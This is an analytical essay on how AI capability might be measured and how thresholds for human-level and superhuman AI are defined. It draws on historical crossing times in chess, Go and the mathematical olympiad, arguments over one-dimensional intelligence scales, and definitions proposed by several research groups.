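Some problems have answers that are hard to find but easy to check. Genewein and colleagues mention recent AI work in mathematics that includes hundreds of manuscripts, many written in Lean. Lean is a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means, but no person has to be able to find the proof.

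A scale needs many such problems, spaced so that each system solves some and fails at others. One way to get them is to vary the size of a problem. For example, we could multiply two large prime numbers and ask a system to find them from the product. Anyone can check the answer by multiplication, and longer numbers make the problem harder. However, Zhou and colleagues decided not to set their levels with generated problems, partly because each kind of problem would have its own scale, and we couldn't compare one scale with another. Factoring a 400-digit number is harder than factoring a 300-digit one, but we can't infer from this how a lead in factoring compares with a lead in designing chips.

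The method behind the Epoch index could put such problems on a common scale, using only records of which systems solved which problems. The scale would describe what is hard for those systems, and the order of difficulty might be different for a new kind of system. We also couldn't place a problem that every system had failed to solve, because it might be slightly too hard for them or impossible.

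Contests between systems don't need a fixed set of problems, because each opponent makes the test harder for the other. They can also place people and superhuman systems on the same scale. Suppose chess program A wins 10 out of 11 games against the best human player, program B does the same against A, and program C does the same against B. If we ignore draws and multiply the odds, the odds of C beating the human player should be 1,000 to 1. This estimate doesn't require a thousand games or a human player who understands how C plays.

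The calculation assumes that strength against one opponent carries over to others. But B might beat A by exploiting a flaw that the human player doesn't have. In the extreme case, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as in rock, paper, scissors, and a single rating for each player can't describe the results. Contests can also have a ceiling on skill. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses will always draw, even if one is far more intelligent than the other.

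Both methods work best where a rule settles who is right or who has won, as in mathematics, programming and games. Much of what people mean by intelligence can't be judged by such a rule. If two systems give a government different advice about a war, people have to judge which advice is wiser, and they may be unable to once both systems understand the situation better than they do.

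## The distance from ordinary person to genius to superhuman system

People draw scales of intelligence that extend far above human level, even though we have no way to measure intelligence there. In *My Childhood Role Model*, Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a graph from his lectures, a horizontal line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the "village idiot" and Einstein marked near its left end and a long stretch to their right. The village idiot and Einstein are very close together. Yudkowsky thinks they seem far apart in everyday life only because we deal with nobody outside that range.

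Nick Bostrom suggests in *Superintelligence* that the gap between the village idiot and Einstein is probably smaller than the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence. If AI improves at a steady pace on such a scale, it will overtake Einstein soon after it overtakes the least able people.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the graph at a conference in 2006 and told Yudkowsky that Einstein "should be way off on the right". Yudkowsky was speechless. He had grown up with science fiction about computers the size of planets, and he put those at the right end. He admits that generalizing from fiction is a fallacy, so his graph needs other arguments to support it.

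### The case for a narrow human range

Yudkowsky's main argument is that all human brains share one design. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and at most minor genetic differences separate them. He thinks the difference in design between either man and a chimpanzee is far greater.

Evolution provides a second argument. According to *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), evolution took about 50 million years to get from the first rat-like creatures to chimpanzees, but only about five million to get from chimpanzees to humans. Going from an average person to Einstein took no further evolution, because people vary that much at random. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) similarly points out that the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*.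 Yudkowsky calls this "incredibly oversimplified" in a footnote, though he thinks a more careful analysis reaches roughly the same conclusion.

The third argument is that the top of the human range is not a natural limit. *Plenty of room above us* attributes our level of intelligence to accidents such as how slowly neurons fire and how large a skull can fit through the birth canal. Yudkowsky adds that people evolved to hunt and to argue over the meat, not to do physics. People have trillions of synapses, yet they need their full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads.

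*Superintelligence FAQ* uses two invented scales to show how much depends on where we put the marks. In both, AI gains two points a year:

| | First scale | Second scale |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 30 | 60 |
| Village idiot | 60 | 90 |
| Average person | 100 | 98 |
| Einstein | 200 | 100 |
| Time for AI to go from village idiot to Einstein | 70 years | 5 years |

The FAQ favors the second scale because it fits the evolutionary history better. But that history shows how long natural selection took, and natural selection doesn't work the way an engineer does. A short time could mean that the improvements were easy to find, or that our ancestors were under unusually strong pressure to become more intelligent.

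The arguments from brain design and evolution also conflict. The FAQ describes the differences in brain structure between chimpanzees and humans as very minor, yet humans have irrigated deserts and driven a car on the Moon. If a minor change in design can make that much difference, then Einstein's brain could perform far better than the village idiot's even if the two were almost the same.

Bostrom compares a superintelligence's relation to us with a man's relation to a mouse. A critic quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, from the reading-group notes on Bostrom's book, asks whether it might be more like an elephant's relation to a mouse. Elephants have much bigger brains than mice but have not taken over the world.

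### Grace's rocket cars

Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, accepts that human brains are very similar but denies that AI will therefore cross the human range quickly, because the smartest people may have better copies of the same brain design.

She imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, though some reach a few hundred miles per hour and others barely move. You are building your own car, which is not yet as fast as the slowest of these. Once it reaches two miles per hour, it could still take two centuries to match the best of them, even though the cars in the yard are so similar. A slow car in the yard may be a rocket car with a broken fuel tank, which takes only an afternoon to fix because somebody has already done almost all the work of designing a fast car, and you haven't done that work for yours.

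Human intelligence might vary for a similar reason. New harmful mutations appear in every generation, and natural selection gradually removes them. Where the two processes balance, everyone carries some harmful mutations and some people carry more than others. Suppose a person with none would score 150 on a test, and each mutation lowers the score by 5 points. Someone with four would score 130 and someone with 14 would score 80. An engineer building a machine that scores 80 would still have to design almost everything that makes a score of 130 possible, or find a completely different way to reach 80. We can't use the gap between the two people to estimate how long the engineer would need to get from 80 to 130.

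Grace also points out that a dead person's brain can closely resemble a living person's. AI reached the level of a dead person long ago, and nobody took this as a sign that it was about to surpass living people.

Her argument removes a reason to expect a quick crossing, but it doesn't show that the crossing will be slow. She grants that the range of human intelligence would be more informative if the harm from a typical mutation matched the difficulty of designing a small improvement. Her analogy also assumes that the engineer doesn't yet have a good design. A company that can make a language model much better by training a larger version is more like an engineer who already has a working rocket car and only has to add fuel. Whether a larger version will surpass the most intelligent humans depends on the company's design, which we can't judge from the similarities between human brains.

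### How long AI took to cross the human range

Past cases give direct evidence about crossing times. Grace and her colleagues at the research group AI Impacts looked for the year AI reached beginner level at a task and the year it matched or passed the best people. The figures come from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) and *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), which covers image recognition, and from Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020).

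| Task | Beginner level | Top human level | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | About 49 |
| English draughts | About 1956 | 1994 | About 38 |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | More than 30 |
| Image recognition | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

For the video game StarCraft, AI Impacts (2020) gives about twenty years from beginner to high professional level.

AI took decades to cross the human range in the board games, which is evidence against the idea that it always does so quickly. But the dates are uncertain. The starting date for chess comes from an unsourced graph in a 1999 book. For the end date, AI Impacts used the year a program's rating passed the highest human rating, rather than 1997, when Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, because winning one match doesn't prove that a program is the stronger player overall. In draughts, the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion,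 Marion Tinsley, before he withdrew because of cancer.

The figure for image recognition is the weakest. The test gave people five guesses to name the object in a picture. AI Impacts based its beginner level on five people, who got between 74% and 89% right. Its trained human level comes from the better of two people who had learned many of the categories, who got 94.9% right. Hardly anyone practises this task, so nobody knows how well a very talented person could do after years of training. With a higher human standard, the crossing would have taken longer.

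The same history can also look slow or sudden depending on the starting point. Grace counts more than 30 years for Go. *Superintelligence FAQ* starts in 1997, when a program given a large advantage beat an 11-year-old, and counts less than 20. It also notes that in September 2015 no program had beaten a professional in a fair game, and that six months later one beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a later project on the same question, found that researchers had tested programs on some tasks only against experts, so there is no record of when those programs passed beginners.

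### The mathematical olympiad, 2024 to 2026

Competition mathematics is a more recent case, and AI progressed faster in it. At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), contestants under 20 try to solve six problems, worth seven points each, in sessions of four and a half hours. In 2024, an AI system from Google solved four of the six, enough for a silver medal, but it needed two to three days, according to Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition*. In 2025, Google and OpenAI each announced that their systems had solved five problems within the time limit and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold. In July 2026, two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced perfect scores.

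An olympiad solution is a written proof that can earn partial credit, so it matters who marks it. In 2025, OpenAI ran its own test under what it described as the same rules as for human contestants, as quoted in *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*. *IMO 2025* (2025), a first-hand account of the event, calls any claim that AI solutions were "officially graded" a misrepresentation at best, since consulting a few individual markers is not the official process. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, written by a marker, explains that the official process uses confidential marking schemes and that markers consult one another to keep their marks consistent. At the closing party, AI company representatives walked around with laptops and asked markers to judge solutions on the spot.

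The public also couldn't use the systems that won gold. *MathArena* (2025), an independent evaluation, found that released models scored below 40% on the 2025 problems.

Official marking may have played a larger part in 2026. The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reports that companies received the problems only after the human contestants had finished. Xiaohongshu said that the olympiad's organisers graded the solutions, but this is the company's own account. An investor, Deedy Das, announced perfect scores for four more models, including one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, but Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) points out that he ran that test himself and that AI agents marked the answers.

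If we take the companies at their word, AI went from silver to a perfect score in two years. That covers only the upper part of the human range, because contestants are already among the best young mathematicians in their countries. The median contestant in 2026 scored 16 points, according to Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents*, and the members of a single national team ranged from 21 points to 42, according to the official site of the IMO (2026). Seven of the 666 contestants also got full marks, so we can't tell from the contest whether the AI systems are better than the best teenagers, let alone the best professional mathematicians.

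The announcements may not show when the ability appeared, either. *We didn't learn much from the IMO*, published by Epoch AI, argues that models available in early 2025 already had much of what they needed to solve hard olympiad problems, and that the summer's results realised this potential.

### Performance, design and time

Yudkowsky's line combines three distances: how much better one mind performs than another, how different their designs are, and how long AI takes to get from one level to the other. One of these can be large while another is small, as in the following cases.

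| Change | Gain in performance | Change in design | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing Grace's broken rocket car | From a crawl to hundreds of miles per hour | One repaired part | An afternoon |
| Improving AlphaGo in 2017 | 89 wins in 100 games against the earlier version | The new version learned only by playing against itself | About five months |
| Solving draughts, 1994 to 2007 | From draws with the world champion to a guaranteed draw against anyone | From a strong player to a complete method for never losing | 13 years |

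The repair is a tiny change that produces a huge gain. In draughts, by contrast, researchers kept working for 13 years after their program matched the champion, and a perfect program would still only draw with a champion who made no mistakes.

The argument from shared brain design is about distance in design, but the conclusion that AI will quickly pass Einstein is about time. Grace's rocket cars show that a short distance in design doesn't guarantee a short time for someone who is still working out the design. Even the distance in design depends on how we count. A mouse also has a hippocampus and a cerebellum, so counting shared parts would put it close to Einstein too.

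Performance also depends on what we count. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, bob unwin9, points out that Einstein and the village idiot both learned their native language without lessons, can work out what other people want, and can predict how ordinary objects will move. The two men are almost level if we count all such abilities, but if we count only contributions to physics, Einstein is far ahead and the village idiot is level with the chimpanzee.

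Chess performance can be measured in Elo ratings. AI Impacts gives ratings of about 800 for a beginner, 2,882 for the highest-rated person and 3,558 for the best program in July 2020. In Elo points, the gap between the beginner and the best person is about three times the gap between the best person and the program, which looks like Hofstadter's version of the graph. If we convert the ratings to the playing strengths they represent, the gap between the best person and the program is about 48 times the gap between the beginner and the best person, which looks like Yudkowsky's. These figures are rough because the ratings for people and programs come from different lists, but we would still have to choose which version to draw if the ratings were more accurate.

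### How much room there is above human experts

Yudkowsky's line also continues far beyond Einstein. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), Kaj Sotala examines how far AI could go, starting from the objection that the world itself limits what intelligence can achieve. The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence argues that errors build up as we predict further ahead and that reducing them takes exponentially more computation, so past some point a more intelligent system would gain very little.

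Sotala uses research on human experts to assess this limit. Experts improve by building mental representations, which let a firefighter recognise a typical garage fire and know what to do. Building them takes practice, prompt feedback and an environment with stable patterns. Weather forecasters and chess masters have all three and become very good, while stockbrokers and intelligence analysts often lack at least one, and many perform poorly. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that highly educated experts were no better at long-term political forecasting than newspaper readers, and Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that such forecasting is impossible.

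Over shorter periods, however, some people forecast much better than others. Tetlock later ran a forecasting contest with questions such as whether Greece would leave the European Union by a certain date. The best participants, called superforecasters, did better than professional intelligence analysts with access to secret information, although most of the questions were outside the superforecasters' own fields. Tetlock scored participants on a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is random guessing. After a year, the superforecasters averaged 0.25 and the other participants 0.37. For a yes-or-no question, this is like giving a probability of about 65% to what actually happened, compared with 57%. By the end of the second year, the superforecasters had reached 0.07, which is like giving a probability of 81%. Their forecasts 300 days ahead were also more accurate than the other participants'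 forecasts 100 days ahead.

Sotala concludes that prediction has real limits, but that nothing shows people are close to them. He thinks AI could improve considerably on human intelligence and may master fields too hard for us. He finds no good lower bound on how long this would take, and thinks AI could plausibly become a major power in the world within days or weeks.

The forecasting results support the first conclusion better than the second. They show that professional analysts had not reached the limit, since superforecasters did better. But superforecasters are human, so we have to extrapolate to say how much better a machine could do. The results also don't show how quickly a machine would improve.

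How far a system can surpass the best human must also differ from one task to another. Nobody can predict a fair coin toss better than chance, but chess programs were still improving 14 years after they passed the best human rating, and AI Impacts knows of no upper limit.

### The dispute over drawing the line

The 2025 LessWrong post *Let's stop making “Intelligence scale” graphs with humans and AI* argues that a person and an AI system cannot share a one-dimensional scale, because no human has a combination of abilities like that of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model could write computer code and speak dozens of languages, but it took hundreds of hours to finish a Pokémon game and produced 401 words when asked for exactly 269.

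Several readers thought the example was unfair or out of date. One pointed out that most people couldn't speak for exactly 269 words without counting. Another reported that OpenAI's o3, a newer model, got the word count right. The author replied that any single failure might soon disappear, but that the sharp differences between what a model can and can't do would still make the graph misleading.

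Another reader defended the single line more strongly. He expected AI to go from worse than people to better than people at almost everything in less than five years. In that case, the line would be a reasonable picture of the overall change, even if it described the models in between badly. The author was not persuaded that it would be a good description even then.

*Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?*, a newsletter article from the same year, defends the line as a simplification. It quotes *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, a parody that argues no machine could be larger than a human because "largeness" could mean height, weight or volume. Yet some machines are clearly larger than us. The article accepts that chimpanzees are better than people at a few mental tasks, but says this stopped mattering once people could reshape the world and chimpanzees survived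 only because we let them.

The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, who helped the newsletter's author work out the argument, still disagrees with part of it. He expects that even very capable AI systems will keep doing some things that look incredibly dumb and are bad for the systems themselves. They may learn to avoid their weak points, as people turn on the light before entering a dark room, but a system that attempts something very big will run into some of them. He still thinks AI is dangerous, but that events would look stranger than in stories where the machine solves every problem smoothly.

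The parody is a good answer to the claim that a machine can never be more intelligent than people because intelligence has many parts. A lorry is larger than a person whether we choose height, weight or volume. But how much larger depends on the measure, because the lorry may be twice as tall and a hundred times as heavy. Yudkowsky's graph has the same problem, because it shows how far apart minds are as well as their order.

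## Defining a line for superintelligence without a single number

Unlike the lorry, a stepladder can be taller than a person but much lighter, so whether it is larger depends on which we measure, height or weight. Some critics think AI systems will always be like the ladder, so nobody will be able to say that one is more intelligent than a person.

### The objection that intelligence has many dimensions

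The technology writer Kevin Kelly makes this objection in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium, 2017). He argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is "a meaningless concept". If intelligence were a single quantity, we should be able to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus by it, but nobody has found such a ranking. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is bad at most things people do.

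Kelly also predicts that no single AI will do everything better than we do. Two centuries after the industrial revolution, machines as a class can outrun and outlift any person, but no one machine beats an average person at every physical task. He argues that engineers can't optimise every dimension at once, so a general-purpose mind will perform worse than specialised ones.

These two claims are hard to reconcile. Kelly can't predict that no AI will beat us at everything without knowing what beating us at everything would mean, and that would be a good definition of "smarter than humans". His point about specialised minds is also weaker than it looks, since a general system could lose to a specialised chess program and still beat every human player.

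In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book, Davis (2014) objected that Bostrom treats intelligence as a potentially infinite quantity with a single value and writes differential equations for it. Davis expected Bostrom to call this a simplification, but thought important parts of the argument depended on it, especially the claim that AI will go from human to superhuman level quickly.

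James Fodor, in *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018), found three meanings of "intelligence" in the same book:

- the ability to do most or all of the cognitive tasks that people can do;
- a quantity on a single dimension;
- skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end.

Fodor argues that Bostrom's case for rapid self-improvement switches from the first meaning of intelligence to the second. Bostrom uses the first to argue that a superintelligence would be better than us at building AI, because building AI is one of the tasks people can do. He uses the second to argue that its intelligence would then grow exponentially, because the rate of improvement depends on how much intelligence it already has. But on the first meaning, there may be no single variable to put into the growth equation, and on the second, a system could have a very high score and still be useless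 at building AI.

A reader replied that an AI could improve several abilities at once. A simple model shows how this could work. Let x be a system's skill at writing software and y its skill at designing chips, and suppose that each skill speeds up gains in the other:

dx/dt = y and dy/dt = x

If both skills start at 1, both grow as eᵗ, so growth can be exponential without a single variable for intelligence. But each skill still needs its own scale, and the result depends on the skills helping each other, which Fodor doubts.

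In *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rob Bensinger replies to Davis that Bostrom himself called the single dimension of intelligence inessential and suggested using a profile of abilities instead. Bostrom also wrote that if we learned a future AI would have an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea what it could do. Bensinger prefers the philosopher David Chalmers's version of the argument, which refers only to programming ability and the reasoning abilities that improve along with it.

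Bensinger's reply is enough for the definition of superintelligence, but not for the forecast of rapid growth. Bostrom's definition compares a system with people one domain at a time, so it uses only Fodor's first meaning.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) have since directed the objection at the definition itself. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the two philosophers define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. But they see no neutral way to decide how much each type of goal and environment should count. A system might score 3.56 under one model of intelligence and get a very different number under another that is about as plausible.

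They also think human level is a poor standard. People treated chess mastery as a peak of intellect until machines achieved it. We also judge intelligence by tasks that suit us and leave out ones we can't do, such as detecting electric fields in water or working out a hundred digits of pi in our heads. Faulting a language model for failing in a setting it wasn't built for is like faulting a person for not doing as well in the sea as a dolphin.

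Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI "strange intelligence" because its abilities are far above human level in some tasks and below it in others, sometimes within a single domain. They expect this to continue as long as AI systems' architecture differs from ours. They would drop the sequence of narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence. They think a system that outperforms us at virtually everything is much less likely than one that far surpasses us in some ways and remains behind in others.

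Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book warning about superintelligence, accept that intelligence is not a single quantity. In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, a page on the book's website, they reply that this is true of animals too, and humans have still far surpassed chimpanzees. In another page, *Doesn’t intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, they imagine a brother who is better at composing music and a sister who is better at writing novels. Neither is clearly smarter, but if he is better at one thing and she is better at two thousand, it seems silly to insist that they are equally intelligent.

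This is convincing up to a point, but the number of skills depends on how we divide them. A stubborn brother could count two thousand kinds of musical composition as separate skills and group everything his sister does under "other". The comparison holds for every way of dividing skills only if he isn't better than her at anything.

### Dominance

We can use dominance (being at least as good at every task and better at some) as a threshold above human level by comparing a system with the best human at each task. The best human will differ from task to task, since the best mathematician is unlikely to be the best lawyer.

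Let aᵢ be the system's score on task i, hᵢ the best human score, and wᵢ the weight we give the task. The system's overall lead is:

lead = w₁(a₁ − h₁) + w₂(a₂ − h₂) + … + wₙ(aₙ − hₙ)

If the system dominates, none of the differences is negative and at least one is positive, so the lead is positive for any set of positive weights. Each task needs only an ordinal scale, because changing the numbers while keeping their order can't change the sign of a difference.

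If a system is worse than the best human at even one task, giving that task enough weight puts the system behind overall. The systems that dominate are therefore the only ones that come out ahead under every positive weighting.

In this invented example, judges mark four tasks out of 100. The last three rows combine the marks with different weights.

| | Best human | System A | System B | System C |
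|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proofs | 80 | 90 | 99 | 85 |
| Programming | 80 | 95 | 99 | 99 |
| Legal advice | 80 | 85 | 95 | 60 |
| Office errands | 80 | 85 | 40 | 95 |
| Equal weights | 80 | 88.8 | 83.3 | 84.8 |
| Half the weight on errands | 80 | 87.5 | 68.8 | 88.2 |
| Half the weight on legal advice | 80 | 87.5 | 87.2 | 76.5 |

System A dominates the best humans, so it beats them in each of the last three rows. Systems B and C both beat them with equal weights, but B falls behind them if errands count for half, and C falls behind them if legal advice does. Which of B and C ranks higher also depends on the weights. Until someone chooses the weights, we can't say which of the two is more intelligent or whether either is past the line.

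Dominance avoids that choice, but it is very strict, because doing badly on a single task disqualifies a system however well it does on the others. It also doesn't distinguish between beating every human slightly and beating them all by a wide margin, so it captures "exceeds" but not "greatly exceeds".

Someone also has to decide which tasks to include. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates another across every environment a computer could simulate, so one system can dominate another only if the list leaves some tasks out. Leaving a task out has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero. If we removed errands from the table, System B would dominate.

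### How current definitions draw the line

Any definition of human-level or superhuman AI has to specify which tasks count, which people to compare the system with, how much better it has to be, and how to combine results from different tasks. Researchers have made these choices in very different ways.

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes levels for AI systems based on how their performance compares with that of adults who have the relevant skill. A "competent" system is at least as good as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, and an "exceptional" one the 99th. A "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The paper also distinguishes narrow systems from general ones, and defines artificial superintelligence as a system that is both superhuman and general.

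A general system gets the highest rating that it achieves on most cognitive tasks. Taken literally, this means a system could count as superintelligent if it beat everyone at 60% of tasks and did badly at the rest. That is a much weaker requirement than Bostrom's "virtually all". The percentiles also end at 100, so, like IQ, they can't measure how far above people a system is.

The lower levels are more demanding than they sound, because a system that matched the median skilled adult at most tasks would have a far wider range of skills than any person. Nobody is a median lawyer, a median surgeon, a median software engineer and a median speaker of forty languages all at once. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, and suggest that a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks would arguably already be a form of superintelligence.

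Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also use levels of generality in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they criticised Morris and colleagues for treating generality as all or nothing and proposed five levels based on the breadth of tasks a system has mastered. These levels describe systems like B and C better, but we would still have to count the tasks.

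OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues note that this definition suggests economic value as a possible measure, but may omit abilities without a clear price, such as artistic creativity. Prices also change. If AI makes a kind of work cheap, that work becomes a smaller part of the economy, so a definition that weights tasks by market value would count it less.

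Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, instead compare a system with one well-educated adult. They divide cognition into ten abilities, following the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of factor analysis. Each ability is worth ten points, and a system with all 100 counts as AGI. They scored two OpenAI models:

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
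|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 had full marks in two abilities and none in a third, so its total depends heavily on how the abilities are weighted. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics each counted for 20% and the other seven abilities shared the remaining 40% equally, GPT-5 would score 74% instead of 57%. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weightings could be reasonable. They also warn that a system could score 90% while being unable to store any long-term memories, so they recommend publishing the whole profile with the total. Because their scale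 ends at the level of a well-educated adult, they use Bostrom's definition for superintelligence.

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) proposes a scale named after the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev's ranking of civilisations by the energy they can use. It rates an AI system from 0 to 1 on ten axes, including planning, memory, tool use and the ability to revise itself. To keep high scores from hiding low ones, it combines them into an index using a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes a root. With two equally weighted axes, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.5 but a geometric mean of 0.3. If any score is zero, the index is zero.

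That rule can throw away a lot of information. If we applied it to the ten abilities in the last table, GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both score zero because neither could store new memories, even though GPT-5 was at least as good at all ten and much better at several.

Chojecki also sets minimum scores for each level. Full AGI, for example, requires a planning score of at least 0.9 and parity with human professionals across all families of tasks. The system must also keep improving itself, work without human repairs as its software environment changes, and find and install new tools that make it better. Chojecki describes superintelligence as being better than humans at any task and treats it as something that a self-improving system develops into.

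This excludes some systems that Good or Bostrom would include. If a company built a system that was better than every person at every task but never let it change itself, the system would get zero for self-revision on Chojecki's scale, and so zero overall. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill has a similar condition, that a system could potentially modify itself. Self-improvement may be a good reason to worry about a system, but it is a different property from being better than people at tasks.

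*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) develops the same scale but keeps a separate score for each family of tasks, based on the system's worst result in that family. To reach a level, a system must pass a threshold in every family. This resembles dominance, with the thresholds in place of the best human scores. The method avoids weights but still requires someone to choose every threshold.

Genewein and colleagues set a much higher bar for superintelligence. A system must reliably outperform a hypothetical group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology. It must do this on virtually all tasks and domains of human interest, and at least about ten times faster.

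Comparing a system with a large group of experts lets us express "greatly exceeds" without a unit. Such a group is more capable than its best member, so it can mark a line well above individual human level. We then only have to judge whether the system did better than the group. With 30,000 experts, the bar represents 300,000 years of expert work, but we don't have to claim that the system is 300,000 times as intelligent as one expert.

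The weakness is that nobody will run the experiment. We could compare a system with what real research fields achieved in a decade, but its training data would probably include their results. For new problems, we would have to guess what the experts would have done. It would be easy to judge a system *superhuman* if it proved a theorem that a field had failed to prove for fifty years, but much harder if it wrote a better plan for reforming a health service.

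| Definition | Tasks | People | How much better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, superintelligence | Most cognitive tasks | Everyone | By any margin |
| OpenAI's charter, AGI | Most economically valuable work | Humans, with no group specified | By any margin |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, AGI | Ten cognitive abilities | A well-educated adult | Matching is enough |
| Chojecki, full AGI | All families of tasks, plus self-improvement | Human professionals | Matching is enough |
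| Genewein and colleagues, superintelligence | Virtually all tasks of human interest | Tens of thousands of experts with ten years | By any margin, but about ten times faster |

All these definitions are hard to apply with existing tests. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) finds that these tests don't cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance. So even when a definition specifies which people to compare a system with, we often don't know how well those people would do.

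### One stubborn weakness

A system that beats the best human at everything except counting the words in its own answers would not dominate people if word counting were on the list of tasks. It would still be superintelligent according to Morris and colleagues, who require only most tasks, and probably according to Genewein and colleagues, who require virtually all.

The more permissive answer seems right. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that people also fail in ways that look absurd. No person would mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle, as an image classifier might, but we fall for optical illusions, and nobody takes that as proof that we lack general intelligence.

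Now suppose the system can't remember anything it learned last week. This is also a single weakness, but it would affect every project that lasts more than a few days. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power. Counting failed tests therefore isn't enough, because one missing ability can spoil thousands of tasks and another only one.

Developers can sometimes work around a weakness, for example by giving a model without long-term memory a very long text to read at the start of each session. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "contortions" and think they create an illusion of general ability. Morris and colleagues want to judge systems by what they can do, not how they do it, so a successful workaround would count.

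Tests of longer tasks could settle much of this disagreement. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the long-text method to fail on work that needs days or weeks of accumulated context. If they are right, a definition based on results will reflect that weakness. If the method works, it is hard to see what the system lacks that matters for a capability threshold.

### A thousand copies of a human-level system

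A company that has trained a human-level system can run many copies of it. No copy is more capable than a person, but a thousand of them could answer a thousand letters in the time a person takes to answer one. However, they might do no better than one copy at finding a difficult proof.

Genewein and colleagues count a collective of millions of copies as one system. A thousand copies at the level of a median person would still fall well short of their definition. But 30,000 copies of a system slightly better than a human expert, each working ten times as fast, would meet it if they coordinated as well as the human group. They could finish the group's ten years of work in one year and do it slightly better, even though no single copy was much more capable than an expert, apart from its speed.

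Davis doubts that speed should impress us. He writes that if machine B runs ten times as fast as machine A, A can do anything B can for someone willing to wait ten times as long. Bensinger replies that saving time is exactly the ability that worries Bostrom. A group of AI scientists who worked a million times faster than people could do about 115 years of thinking in an hour, although experiments might slow them down.

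Extra speed can make a system more capable only when there is a deadline. For example, it could allow a system to cure a disease during an epidemic rather than a century later. A capability threshold therefore has to specify how long a system gets and how many copies its owner can run. Otherwise, the same model could fall below the threshold on one computer and above it in a data centre.

### People equipped with AI

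People become more capable as their tools improve, so a threshold based on human performance rises. If we let people use AI, they could match any AI by asking it to do the task for them, and no AI would ever be superhuman.

This is why Genewein and colleagues give their experts only the technology of 2010. They add that ten years would not be enough for the group to build a superintelligence and then ask it for the answer. Real researchers worked under similar conditions from 2010 to 2020 and didn't build one.

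The choice of 2010 is arbitrary. The bar can still be clear, but it is uneven because some tasks are newer than that. Nobody in 2010 could have written an app in Swift, a programming language that Apple released in 2014, so a fairly ordinary system would beat the 2010 experts at that task. The list would have to leave out such tasks or describe them more generally, for example as writing an app that does a certain job.

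Genewein and colleagues also consider a definition that would avoid choosing a date. A system would count as superintelligent when it did as well alone as with a large group of people. An AI that scored 90 alone and 97 with human help, for instance, would not count, because people would still be adding something. They decided against this "human obsolescence" definition, partly because it might be much harder to meet. If people with AI tools can keep contributing to very advanced systems, a system could outperform every unaided human organisation and still not qualify.

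### Tasks that only humans value

A list of tasks of "human interest" will include writing a funny wedding speech, which would not interest a dolphin. Chilson and Schwitzgebel rightly consider this standard anthropocentric. Morris and colleagues choose such tasks on purpose, because they want to measure what people value, including social and artistic things.

Whether this is a fault depends on what the threshold is for. It would be a fault in a theory of intelligence meant to cover every possible creature. But someone who wants to know when AI could take over the work of governments and laboratories has good reason to test it on that work rather than on unrelated skills, such as finding acorns.

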